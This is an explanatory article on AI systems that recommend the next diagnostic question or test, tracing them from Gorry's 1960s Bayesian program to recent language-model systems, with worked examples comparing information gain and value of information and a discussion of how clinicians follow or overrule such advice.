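# AI that recommends the next diagnostic question or test: how well it chooses, and when clinicians follow or overrule it

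## What does a system that recommends the next diagnostic question do?

Diagnostic decision support is software that helps clinicians work out what is wrong with a patient. Most of it produces an answer, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. A smaller group of programs recommends the next question to ask the patient, or the next physical examination, blood test or scan to do. The idea dates from the 1960s and has come back now that large language models can converse with patients. In *A Stepwise Approach to Diagnostic Excellence*, an article for Mayo Clinic Platform, Halamka and Cerrato criticise most medical algorithms for still going straight from symptoms to a final diagnosis. They favour what Julie Adler-Milstein and colleagues call "wayfinding", meaning help with the steps in between.

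These systems follow a policy, which is a rule that uses what the clinician knows about the patient so far to choose the next question or test, or to stop. In recent systems, the policy is usually trained on data. Early systems used a calculation that anyone could do by hand, given enough time.

### One consultation, step by step

*Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, 1967) introduces its program with a patient whose only known complaint is a persistent cough. The program works out which diseases could explain the cough, then requests a chest X-ray. Gorry's example has no numbers, so the version below adds illustrative ones, along with an extra question and an extra test.

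The program begins with a differential, the list of diagnoses still considered possible with a probability for each. For this cough, the differential is bronchitis at 80%, pneumonia at 15% and tuberculosis at 5%. The policy recommends asking whether the patient has had a fever. Suppose fever occurs in 10% of patients with bronchitis, 80% of those with pneumonia and 60% of those with tuberculosis, and the patient answers yes. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence, multiplies each disease's earlier probability by the chance of that answer under that disease, then rescales the products to add up to one. For pneumonia the product is 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. The three products add up to 0.23, so the probability of pneumonia rises to 0.12 / 0.23, or 52%.

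| What the clinician has learned | Bronchitis | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent cough | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Fever: yes | 35% | 52% | 13% |
| Chest X-ray: shadow on the lung | 1% | 79% | 20% |
| Sputum test for tuberculosis: negative | 1% | 96% | 2% |

Each recommendation depends on the earlier answers. If the patient had answered no, the probability of bronchitis would have risen to about 94%, and the same policy might not have recommended an X-ray.

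After the X-ray, pneumonia leads with 79%. Whether to stop there depends on the stopping rule, the condition under which the system ends its questions and commits to a diagnosis. A crude rule might be to stop once any disease passes 75%, and it would leave a one-in-five chance of tuberculosis unexamined. Gorry's program instead weighed the cost of each test against the expected cost of a wrong diagnosis, and stopped when no remaining test was worth its price. Say that missing tuberculosis costs 1,000 units, on whatever scale the users have agreed. Settling on pneumonia after the X-ray then carries an expected loss of about 200. A sputum test that costs 10 units and detects nine cases in ten, with no false alarms, brings the expected loss down to about 20, so the program recommends it. Once the test comes back negative, the remaining 2.4% chance of tuberculosis is worth 24 units. A scan costing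 50 cannot pay for itself, and the program stops. (The small chance of bronchitis is left out of this sum.)

These calculations assume that the program is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If half of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% probability of tuberculosis actually have the disease, it will stop recommending questions or tests too early, and its output will not reveal the error.

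The physician can override the recommendation of any of these steps, either by skipping the step or by doing another instead. Gorry's program kept the expected loss of every option it had considered, so a user who overruled its first choice could get the second best. A user with a hunch could also request the test most likely to prove or disprove it.

Adherence, the opposite of an override, means following a recommendation, fully or in part, whether or not it is right. Over-reliance means following recommendations that are wrong. Suppose the cough began a week after the patient started an ACE inhibitor, a blood-pressure drug that often causes coughing, and the program's list of causes contains no drugs. A physician who knows about the drug but orders the X-ray because the program recommends it is over-relying. Under-reliance means rejecting recommendations that are right, such as refusing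 to order the sputum test because the X-ray looked like ordinary pneumonia. The sputum test in the example found nothing, but it was still the right test to recommend because there was a one-in-five chance of a dangerous and treatable disease. Judging an override by how the case turned out will therefore often lead to the wrong conclusion.

### From Gorry's program to language models

Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed Bayes' rule for medical diagnosis in 1959, and Homer Warner soon applied it to congenital heart disease. Warner's program needed all the findings before it could start. Gorry made collecting the findings part of the problem, and he and the physician Octo Barnett presented the work to medical readers. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) describes a store of medical knowledge, a procedure for interpreting signs and symptoms, and a procedure that re-evaluates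 the possible tests as information comes in. A companion paper, *Experience with a Model of Sequential Diagnosis* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968), lists what further information to collect among the decisions that any physician faces, along with which diseases are most probable and what a misdiagnosis would lead to.

Gorry tried the program on twelve real case histories of bone tumours, with nine possible tumour types and thirty-two possible tests. Whenever the program chose a test, the result came from the case file. This is an offline evaluation, meaning that a policy is judged on simulated cases or past records without being used on patients. Gorry concluded from this and other trials that choosing tests one at a time could substantially reduce the number of tests. The conclusion is plausible, but the bone tumour trial counted every test as a loss of one unit and every misdiagnosis as a loss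 of 100,000, figures that Gorry called quite arbitrary.

Borst (1999), in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, a commentary written three decades later, reexamined the published heart-disease results, which covered 35 diseases and 57 signs and symptoms. The program had assigned the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.69 for diseases with more than ten cases in the test set, and 0.26 for those with ten or fewer. Borst acknowledged that the difference could be due to chance. The more likely explanation is that the program was better at diagnosing common diseases than rare ones, which matters a good deal for a policy that uses those same probabilities to choose its questions.

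The most fully developed successor was Pathfinder, which researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began in 1983 to help pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from tissue under the microscope. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, explained the need for it by citing a large study of malignant lymphoma, in which specialists had to change up to 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases. Pathfinder covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features, linked by over 14,000 probabilities, most of which came from one expert's judgement.

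Heckerman and colleagues describe a session with a diagnostic program. The program first shows the probability of each disease given only that a surgeon has removed a lymph node. The pathologist reports that follicles, which are round clusters of immune cells, fill more than 90% of the section, lie back to back and show a marked polarity. On request, the program lists the four features most worth looking for next, with monocytoid cells (another kind of immune cell) at the top. A chart shows how each possible finding would change the relative probability of the two leading diseases, along with the cost of looking, which here is almost nothing. The pathologist finds that the cells are prominent, and only one disease remains, the early phase of AIDS. Not every session narrows to one disease, and the pathologist may stop whenever further observations no longer seem worth the cost.

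*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* found that the system was as accurate as the expert whose knowledge it contained, and practising pathologists and trainees used a commercial version, Intellipath. But programs of this type took a lot of work to build and were hard to keep up to date. Borst reports that more than 35 person-years of work went into the knowledge base of QMR, a comparable program for internal medicine, and lists acceptance by clinicians among the problems still unsolved after thirty years.

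Language models remove most of the work of building such a system. They have learned medicine from text, so nobody has to write down 14,000 probabilities, and they can put a question in ordinary words. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced a benchmark on which a model or a physician must request each piece of a case before seeing it. It also introduced MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that coordinates existing models to choose the questions and tests. In 2026 *Nature* published papers on two more systems, the German MIRA and Google's AMIE, which take a history by chat and order tests. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Arztgespräch per Chatbot?*, both teams had tested their systems on AI-simulated patients built from real data, and neither considered its system ready for practice. Gorry's program could list the expected loss of every alternative, so a reader could look up why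 a question came next. A language model can offer reasons, but there is no table of probabilities and losses behind them for a reader to check.

### Who asks the questions

These systems differ in where they stand between clinician and patient, and an override means something different in each position.

Gorry's program and Pathfinder advise a clinician, who asks the questions. Language models can fill the same role. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue to Questions Generation for Evidence-based Medical Guideline Agent Development*, studied them as ambient assistants that suggest questions, grounded in medical evidence, while physician and patient are talking. A clinician overrides such a system by skipping the suggested question, asking a different one, or ending the consultation while the software still has something to recommend. Overrides are hard to count, because a pathologist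 who looks for the third feature on Pathfinder's list of four has partly followed the advice, and one who never opens the list has not overruled it.

Other software checks the record in the background and flags what is missing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of one such tool, AI Consult, at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. AI Consult reviews the electronic record each time the clinician leaves a key field, such as the notes or the diagnosis. Green means no concern, yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may ignore, and red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. Missing vital signs, for instance, trigger a red. Clinicians override the tool by leaving the bell unopened, or by acknowledging the pop-up and carrying on as before. An earlier version ran only when a clinician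 clicked a button, so clinicians could decline its advice without seeing it. AI Consult compares what the clinician has written with what ought to be there, rather than putting questions in order, and a clinician who took the patient's temperature but forgot to record it gets the same flag as one who never took it. Evidence about these flags is therefore only indirect evidence of how clinicians treat a learned sequence of questions.

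The software can also question the patient itself and hand a summary to the clinician. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that does this, and tested it with patient actors in 60 scenarios. g-AMIE takes a general history until it has enough information for a first differential diagnosis, then asks narrower questions to distinguish between the competing diagnoses. It stops when its confidence in a refined diagnosis is high or when it reaches a limit on the number of turns. A separate component screens every message to keep diagnoses and treatment advice from the patient. The physician later receives the transcript, a structured note and a draft message to the patient, and can edit the note and the draft, sign off, or request a follow-up consultation.

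The physician sees the case only after the software has chosen every question and the patient has answered, so the physician can't overrule a question. The physician can still overrule the conclusion, or the decision to stop, by going back to the patient. But that requires noticing that something is missing from the history, which may go unread. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients in a clinic. Physicians looked at the transcript before only 44 of 98 visits, according to Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future*.

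### Why advice about the next step is different

A physician can check a diagnosis proposed by software against the findings, but software that proposes questions influences which findings are collected in the first place. Suppose the policy in the cough case had never recommended the sputum test. The record would contain a fever, a shadow on the lung and a diagnosis of pneumonia, all consistent with each other. A colleague reviewing the record would see nothing wrong, because it would not show that a useful test had been left out.

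Warner, Rutherford and Houtchens (1972) pointed out in *A Sequential Bayesean Approach to History Taking and Diagnosis* that in programs with fixed branches, where each reply sends the patient down one path or another, a single atypical reply could prevent the program from ever asking the questions vital to recognising the problem. A policy that recalculates after every answer is less vulnerable to this problem than a fixed tree, but it still chooses later questions based on earlier answers, so a misleading answer near the start can steer it away from the evidence that would correct the error.

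Overrides affect the evidence in the same way. If the physician skips the sputum test, nobody learns what it would have shown, and reviewers can seldom tell from the record alone whether skipping it was wise.

Heckerman and colleagues let Pathfinder recommend which observations to make next, but not a diagnosis. They judged advice about observations safer because the best diagnosis to act on depends on what the patient wants. With a 90% chance of mononucleosis and a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease, one patient would choose harsh treatment now and another would wait. Pathfinder contained the preferences of only one person, its own pathology expert. Changing those preferences could significantly change the diagnosis it would have recommended, but had little effect on the observations it recommended. These often stayed similar even when the preferences were replaced with a crude measure that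 counted only confusions between benign and malignant disease.

That was an informal check in one specialty, where omissions are easier to correct than in a consultation. A section of lymph node stays on its slide, so a second pathologist can look for whatever the program left out. If a question is missed in a consultation, someone has to suspect the omission and contact the patient again to get the answer.

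## How does such a system choose the next question?

Before Gorry's program could choose a test, someone had to assign a number to the harm from each kind of error. Several recent systems avoid this by choosing the question whose answer should, on average, most reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis (the highest expected information gain). Other systems learn by trial and error which question to ask, or let a language model choose without an explicit calculation.

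### Entropy and expected information gain

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a differential, in bits. Each diagnosis contributes its probability times the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that probability, and entropy is the total. It is 0 bits when one diagnosis is certain, 1 bit when two are equally likely, and 2 bits when four are. Claude Shannon defined entropy in 1948. Dennis Lindley used it in 1956 to score experiments before anyone runs them, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026). Lindley's score is the current entropy minus the probability-weighted average of the entropy after each possible outcome.

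In this example, a system can ask a patient with a headache either question A, "Does light hurt?", or question B, "Did the headache peak within a minute?" All the figures are invented.

| Diagnosis | Probability now | Chance of "yes" to A | Chance of "yes" to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tension headache | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Migraine | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Brain haemorrhage | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

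The three diagnoses contribute 0.4422, 0.5305 and 0.1129 bits, so the current entropy is 1.086 bits. The chance of a "yes" to question A is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.38 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.374. Bayes' rule then gives a new differential, with its own entropy, for each answer.

| Answer | Chance of this answer | Tension headache | Migraine | Haemorrhage | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 0.374 | 0.160 | 0.813 | 0.027 | 0.806 |
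| A: no | 0.626 | 0.863 | 0.121 | 0.016 | 0.649 |
| B: yes | 0.0344 | 0.174 | 0.331 | 0.494 | 1.470 |
| B: no | 0.9656 | 0.615 | 0.382 | 0.003 | 0.987 |

After question A, the average entropy is 0.374 × 0.806 + 0.626 × 0.649 = 0.708 bits, a gain of about 0.38. After question B, it is 0.0344 × 1.470 + 0.9656 × 0.987 = 1.004 bits, a gain of about 0.08. The system chooses question A, about light, because it has the larger gain.

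A "yes" to B would raise the probability of haemorrhage from 2% to 49%, but also raise the entropy, because the diagnosis would be less certain. Expected information gain measures only how concentrated the probabilities become, not how much worse it is to miss a haemorrhage than a migraine.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula for the same quantity, the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the diagnosis were known. This version makes B's low score easier to understand. About 97% of patients like this one would say no to B, so the answer carries only 0.22 bits in total, and B could not gain more than that. A question whose answer is hard to predict can also gain little. The paper gives an example from the game 20 Questions, where the player must identify a famous person. Whether the person prefers thrash metal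 to death metal is hard to predict, but it would be almost as hard to predict if the player knew who the person was, so asking gains only about 0.01 bits. Asking whether the person is European gains 0.80 bits.

After each answer, the system updates the differential and rescores the remaining questions. B's gain rises slightly, to 0.09 bits, if light hurts the headache patient and falls to 0.07 if it doesn't, assuming that the two answers are unrelated once the diagnosis is known. Whether the system ever asks B depends on the other available questions and the stopping rule.

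Choosing one question at a time can miss a pair of questions that are informative only together. Planning several questions ahead would find such pairs, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly. *Project Hermes* (2026), which describes a system for checking health predictions from wearable devices, reports that the one-step method gained 94% as much information as looking three steps ahead, and took one or two seconds instead of more than thirty. The data were synthetic, so the 94% figure may not hold in a clinic.

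### Where the probabilities come from

The headache calculation needs the probability of every answer under every diagnosis. *MedKGI* (2025) calculates information gain from an explicit table of these probabilities, using the same formula as the headache example. It then passes the highest-scoring symptoms to a language model that acts as the doctor. Other systems have no such table and get the probabilities from a language model.

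The probabilities a language model gives can be inconsistent. One can calculate the chance that a patient has migraine and finds light painful in two ways. The first multiplies the chance of migraine by the chance that light hurts a patient with migraine. The second multiplies the chance that light hurts this patient by the chance of migraine if it does. The laws of probability require both to give the same result. Choudhury and colleagues point out that language models generally give different results, and found that the choice of method strongly affects how well the questions work. They also found that models, including GPT-4o, put too much confidence in a few hypotheses and kept proposing ones that earlier answers had ruled out. Their system therefore checks every hypothesis against all the answers so far and discards those that do not fit.

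### ACTMED: simulating the result before ordering the test

*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the idea to laboratory tests. Its system, ACTMED, considers one disease at a time and follows these steps in each round.

1. The language model reads a short description of the patient and gives the probability of the disease as a number between 0 and 1. This is the prior.
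2. For each test not yet done, the model invents ten plausible results for this patient.
3. The model reads the description again with each invented result added, and gives a new probability, the posterior.
4. ACTMED measures how far each posterior lies from the prior, and averages the ten distances to score the test.
5. It divides the score by the logarithm of the test's cost and recommends the test with the highest quotient.
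6. The clinician does the test, or a different one, and the real result goes into the description for the next round.

The distance in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a prior p and a posterior q, it equals q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). If the prior is 10%, the divergence is zero for a result that leaves the probability unchanged and 1.08 bits for one that raises it to 60%.

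Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues prefer expected KL divergence to expected reduction in entropy, but the two are equal whenever a test's possible posteriors average back to the prior, as Bayes' rule requires. They argue that entropy goes up when a test raises a patient's probability from 10% to 60%, so a score based on entropy may favour a useless test that leaves the system confidently wrong. This considers only one of the test's possible results. If the test raises the probability to 60% in 15% of patients and lowers it to about 1.2% in the rest, the average is still 10%, and both measures equal 0.245 bits. They can differ when a language model supplies ten posteriors, because these can easily fail to average back to the prior. KL did give somewhat better accuracy in ACTMED's tests, but that may be due more to the model's inconsistent probabilities than to the measures themselves. The paper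 also gives the KL formula in one direction in its main text and in the opposite direction in its pseudocode, and the two can rank tests differently.

In the first round for one hepatitis C patient, the liver enzyme AST scored 0.316, ahead of bilirubin at 0.191 and ALT, another liver enzyme, at 0.172. After the AST result came back, ALT's score fell to 0.014 and no remaining test scored above 0.028. Damaged liver cells release both enzymes, so measuring ALT as well would have added little information.

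ACTMED uses the same measure to decide when to stop. It takes a 50% probability as the threshold for diagnosing the disease and sets a target probability based on how far the current estimate is from that threshold. It orders another test only if the expected KL divergence of at least one remaining test is as large as the KL divergence of moving from the current estimate to the target. A setting called γ adjusts the target, and in the experiments ACTMED ordered fewer tests when γ was higher.

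The score is an average over the invented results, so it is right only if those results occur about as often as they would in real patients. But the instructions for step 2 call for varied results instead of one repeated value, and those for kidney disease call for edge cases and outliers as well as typical values. The division by cost also deserves some caution. It uses a logarithm, which shrinks differences in price, so a 1,000-dollar scan counts as only one and a half times as expensive as a 100-dollar blood test. The experiments gave every test the same cost, so they didn't test whether this division works.

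### What MedClarify adds to information gain

ACTMED chooses from a fixed list of tests, whereas *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) writes its own questions for the patient. A language model first lists five possible diagnoses, with a confidence score for each. It then writes questions meant to count against the leading diagnosis and in favour of another on the list, plus an exploratory question about unlisted diseases. For every question, the model produces two new differentials, one assuming the patient says yes and one assuming the patient says no.

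MedClarify then gives each question a score with three parts. The first, information gain, has a weight of 0.5 and rewards questions that narrow the differential. The second, with a weight of 0.35, rewards questions whose two answers lead to unrelated kinds of disease. The system judges this by comparing the diagnoses' chapters in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. A language model rated the similarity of each pair of chapters in advance, giving cancers and blood diseases 0.50, for example, and infections and hormonal diseases 0.20. The third part, with a weight of 0.15, works against the first by rewarding questions that leave a broad range of diagnoses open, so that the system does not settle on one explanation too early.

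The second part of the score is meant to favor questions that can rule out a whole family of diseases over those that separate two types of pneumonia. How well it works depends on how closely the chapters match the distinctions that matter to the patient. ICD-11 puts tension headache, migraine and bleeding in the brain in its nervous system chapter, so this part of the score would be the same for both headache questions.

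MedClarify's score also departs from standard information gain by giving "yes" and "no" a weight of one half each, however likely they are. In the headache example, question A would still gain about 0.36 bits. Only 3% of patients would answer "yes" to question B, but the formula weights that answer as though half of them would, so the gain comes out at −0.14 bits. True expected information gain is never negative. When a rare answer would settle the diagnosis, equal weights instead make the question look much more useful than it is.

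After the patient answers, MedClarify uses Bayes' rule to combine the new evidence with its earlier scores, then slightly flattens the result to prevent one diagnosis from dominating too soon. Wong and colleagues added this update because a language model that only rereads the growing case description tends to rely on the same few details and lose its earlier inferences. The system stops after ten questions, or earlier if the leading diagnosis scores above 0.97 or is more than 0.85 ahead of the second. Wong and colleagues also argue that the confidence scores need only rank the diagnoses correctly. This seems inconsistent with the formula, because entropy depends on the size of the scores, so two sets of scores that rank the diagnoses identically can lead to different questions.

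### Learning a policy from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model learns to choose questions through practice instead of using a formula. It works through many cases, receives a reward at the end of each, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to higher rewards. The designer decides what to reward. *CDPR* (2026) explains that rewarding only the correct diagnosis is not enough, because a work-up with a few well-chosen tests then receives the same reward as one that reaches the same diagnosis after many redundant tests. Designers usually address this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each question or test.

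*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes LA-CDM, a system trained on the hospital records of 2,400 patients. Each patient had one of four conditions: appendicitis, or inflammation of the gallbladder, the pancreas or pouches in the bowel wall. A language model first gives the most likely diagnosis and its confidence from 0 to 10. The same model then uses that hypothesis and everything known about the patient to either request one more test or commit to a diagnosis. It learns when to stop testing, so there is no separate stopping rule.

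The model receives a fixed reward for a correct diagnosis and a fixed penalty for a wrong one, and each test it orders subtracts an amount based on the hospital's price list. Bani-Harouni and colleagues scaled these deductions so that ordering every test would exactly cancel the reward for a correct diagnosis. The listed prices total $9,890, so a CT scan at $1,306 removes 13% of the reward, an MRI scan at $4,866 nearly half, and a complete blood count less than 1%. Because a wrong diagnosis always lowers the model's total more than any amount of testing, ordering a test raises the total if it changes a wrong diagnosis into a correct one.

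During training, the model works through the same patient's case several times, and its choices vary between attempts. The training method, called group relative policy optimisation, compares the rewards for these attempts and makes the choices in the better ones more likely. Separate training improves the confidence estimates by giving high confidence the largest reward when the hypothesis is right and the largest penalty when it is wrong.

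The test prices used in training affect which tests the model orders. Including test costs in the reward lowered the average bill from $1,428 to $1,296 per patient, while average accuracy across the four conditions fell from 82.3% to 81.3%. In another experiment, Bani-Harouni and colleagues made the complete blood count extremely expensive. The share of patients for whom the model ordered it fell from 19.2% to 2.5%, and accuracy also fell because the test had been useful.

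Training on past records also limits what the model can learn. If the patient's doctors never ordered a test, the record has no result for it, so the model gets a message that the test is unavailable and that it should choose something else. Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge that the model can therefore learn to skip unnecessary steps in the doctors' work-ups, but not find better ones that the doctors never tried.

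Subtracting a penalty for each question can also teach a model to ask too few. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical language model on simulated patients, for whom they could calculate the best possible policy exactly. The reward was the value of the final action minus 0.03 per question, so an action worth 0.90 after three questions received a reward of 0.81. On simulated chest and abdominal pain, the best policy asked 3.9 questions on average. The untrained model asked 2.5, and training reduced this to 1.8, even though the average reward rose from 0.251 to 0.285. A model can easily reduce the penalty by asking fewer questions, but a reward given only at the end does not show which questions helped.

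To remedy this, Murphy and Saenz gave the model extra credit, during training only, each time an answer reduced the entropy of the differential (strictly, of the patient's hidden level of risk). The average reward, scored without this credit, rose to 0.313, though the model still asked only 2.1 questions. The size of the credit needs tuning for each task. On a simulated task of choosing a dose of blood thinner, where the best policy asks about 2.8 questions, the model asked 1.2 questions with a small credit, 2.7 with a medium one and 4.1 with a large one. The medium credit came closest to the best policy's number, but its average reward was slightly lower than with no credit.

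A policy can in principle be trained to choose questions by their value of information, which is the expected improvement in the patient's outcome from knowing an answer before deciding what to do. The simulated tasks come close to this because their rewards depend on how bad each action would be for each type of patient. LA-CDM's reward does not come close, because it penalizes every wrong diagnosis equally.

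### Leaving the choice to the language model

The simplest method is to tell a language model to ask questions until it can make a diagnosis. The basic instruction in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* does little more than that. MAI-DxO, from the same paper, has one model play a panel of doctors who debate the next step, but the paper gives no formula for scoring the options. As a comparison for ACTMED, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues gave a model the known findings and the list of remaining tests, and asked which "would be the most informative" to do next, and the model replied with only the name of a test.

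A model asked for the most informative test may not work out which one it is. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues asked the models to name the three best tests for each disease before showing them any patient. When the models later chose tests for individual patients with possible diabetes, they almost always picked from those three. They seem to have been recalling which tests are generally useful, with little regard for what was already known about the patient. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026), summarising work on an earlier system called MediQ, reports that directly telling language models to ask questions can make their diagnoses worse.

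There is some direct evidence from outside medicine that calculation helps. Choudhury and colleagues found that choosing questions by expected information gain raised the success rate in the game 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting. These comparisons used models from 2024 and 2025, and later models may well choose better without a formula. The game is also much simpler than taking a medical history, because it has one correct answer and a player who answers truthfully.

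### What each method needs and what a clinician can inspect

| Method | What it needs | What a clinician can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit probabilities, as in *MedKGI* | The probability of each finding under each disease | Every number behind the choice |
| ACTMED | A language model that invents realistic test results and gives consistent probabilities | The current probability, the invented results and a score for every test |
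| MedClarify | A language model's differential and predicted responses to each answer, plus a table of chapter similarities | Five diagnoses with confidence scores after every answer |
| LA-CDM | Past cases with known diagnoses and test results, plus a reward and a price list | The leading diagnosis, a confidence from 0 to 10 and a written reason for the next step |
| Prompting alone | The case so far and an instruction | Whatever reasons the model writes |

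ACTMED's scores let a clinician who is considering an override compare the alternatives. If the laboratory could not measure AST in the hepatitis patient, the scores would show that bilirubin was the next best choice and how much less information it was expected to provide. A clinician who disagreed with one of the invented results could also see how it had affected the score. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues intend clinicians to overrule suggestions in this way and rerun the calculation with the result of a different test.

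LA-CDM displays a hypothesis and writes a reason before each action, but neither is a calculation that produces the action. A clinician can see that the model's hypothesis is appendicitis, with a confidence of 7, and that it recommends a CT scan, but gets no ranking of the other tests. The written reason may not help much, because a language model's explanation often does not reflect how it reached its answer. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite this problem as a reason for calculating scores outside the model. Systems that rely on prompting alone have the same problem.

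A clinician using ACTMED or MedClarify can check the arithmetic but cannot trace where the probabilities came from. If the language model estimates a patient's risk of hepatitis at 0.3, that figure is not calculated from a table of patients, and a differently worded request might have produced 0.2. With Pathfinder, a pathologist who doubted a probability could discuss it with the expert who had supplied it.

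## What goes wrong when questions are chosen for expected information gain?

### An informative question can be worthless

The headache patient has a 2% chance of a brain haemorrhage. Expected information gain ranks question A, "Does light hurt?", well above question B, "Did the headache peak within a minute?" But the clinician also has to decide whether to order a scan. Suppose a scan finds every haemorrhage but causes 40 units of harm, counting radiation, cost and delay, and a missed haemorrhage causes 1,000 units.

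If the clinician asks nothing, scanning has a loss of 40 units and not scanning has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so it is better not to scan. Scanning becomes better once the probability of haemorrhage passes 40 / 1,000, or 4%. A question can reduce the expected loss only if one of its answers would raise the probability above 4%.

| Answer | Chance of this answer | Probability of haemorrhage | Expected loss without a scan | Loss with a scan | Best choice |
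|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 0.374 | 2.7% | 26.7 | 40 | No scan |
| A: no | 0.626 | 1.6% | 16.0 | 40 | No scan |
| B: yes | 0.0344 | 49.4% | 494 | 40 | Scan |
| B: no | 0.9656 | 0.3% | 3.1 | 40 | No scan |

The value of information is the expected loss of the best decision now, minus the average expected loss of the best decision after each answer. After question A the clinician does not scan either way, and the average loss is 0.374 × 26.7 + 0.626 × 16.0 = 20, so the question has a value of 0. After question B the average loss is 0.0344 × 40 + 0.9656 × 3.1, or about 4.4, so the question is worth about 15.6 units. Information gain picks the worthless question. (Question A would be worth something if the clinician also had to choose between treatments for migraine and tension headache, but working out how much would again require figures for harm.)

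The mismatch gets worse as the dangerous disease gets rarer, because a question cannot gain more information than its answer contains. A perfect version of question B, to which every patient with a haemorrhage says yes and everyone else says no, would be worth 19.2 units but would gain only 0.14 bits, compared with 0.38 for question A. For a disease that affects one in 1,000 patients with these symptoms, even a perfect question would gain only 0.011 bits, whether the disease is a harmless rash or a torn aorta.

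Choosing tests by expected information gain can lead to too many risky tests. False positives lower a test's expected information gain because they make a positive result less informative, but the formula leaves out the harm from the biopsy or second scan that follows. A value-of-information calculation can include that harm. If one scan in twenty shows a harmless abnormality whose follow-up does 200 units of harm, the average scan does 10 more units of harm, and the threshold for scanning rises from 4% to 5%. Unnecessary testing is already common. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite an estimate, from a 2018 article on hospital inpatients, that 40 to 60% of diagnostic tests are unnecessary. That figure describes existing practice, so it doesn't show how many tests a policy for choosing them might add or save.

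### Does weighting by harm help?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Information Seeking*, tested the idea by training copies of the same small language model on the same 17,813 partly completed cases, changing only which question counted as the right one to ask next. They trained one copy to choose the question with the highest expected information gain, and another to choose the question expected to most reduce the loss from a wrong diagnosis, which they set at 1 to 3 units depending on the severity of the patient's actual disease. The cases came from DDXPlus, a public collection of synthetic patients, and covered nine diseases with overlapping symptoms.

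Over three training runs, the model trained on information gain missed an average of 6.45% of severe diseases, while the one trained on severity missed 4.55%. The severity-trained model also had higher overall accuracy (93.2% versus 91.2%) and asked 0.14 more questions per conversation. In one run, a third model was trained with a loss that treated every wrong diagnosis as equally bad, and it missed 6.9% of severe diseases. The improvement therefore seems to come from the severity weights and not just from replacing entropy with a loss.

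Li and colleagues also compared the two ways of choosing at the same 2,000 points in unfinished conversations. At most points the choice between them made no difference, but at 11.4% they openly conflicted, with one question reducing uncertainty more and another reducing the severity-weighted loss more.

These results support weighting by harm, but the advantage was small when both models had to ask the same number of questions. After ten questions, the severity-trained model missed 6.3% of severe diseases and the model trained on information gain missed 6.75%, a difference of three patients among 667. After fifteen, the difference was four patients. When only one question was allowed, the model trained on information gain missed fewer (37.0% against 38.5%). In the main comparison, every conversation ended when the severity-weighted loss was low enough, which may have favoured the model trained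 to reduce that loss. The argument against information gain is strongest when the severe disease is rare, but the experiment did not test this, because two-thirds of its test patients had a disease that counted as severe.

Asking only what can change the decision may also save questions. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tried this with six standard clinical scores, including HEART, which sorts patients with chest pain into low, moderate and high risk. A language model reads the notes, and then a fixed rule, not a learned policy, calculates which scores are still possible. Suppose a patient has 2 points so far and no result for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage that can add 0 to 2 points. The final score could be from 2 to 4, and low risk ends at 3, so the program asks for the result. If the patient had 0 points, troponin could not change the category, so the program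 would not ask.

On 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, this rule led to 0.92 questions per case, compared with 1.78 when asking for every missing finding. Both methods put 99.4% of patients in the right category. An AI agent that chose its own questions did about as well, with 99.6% accuracy and 0.99 questions per case, though 9.5% of its questions could not have changed the result. A capable model may therefore already avoid most pointless questions on a task this well defined.

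### Cost terms and fixed questions

Other remedies keep information gain and add to it. *EvoClinician* (2026), which describes a self-improving diagnostic agent, defines the efficiency of a step as its information gain divided by its cost. ACTMED divides by the logarithm of the cost, and MAI-DxO has one member of its simulated panel watch costs and another challenge the leading diagnosis. Dividing by cost makes expensive tests less likely to be chosen, but it doesn't help the headache patient, because questions A and B take the same few seconds and A still scores higher. A ratio also doesn't show when to stop, because a nearly useless question can score well if its cost is close to zero. Subtracting the cost from the value of information, measured in the same units, solves both problems.

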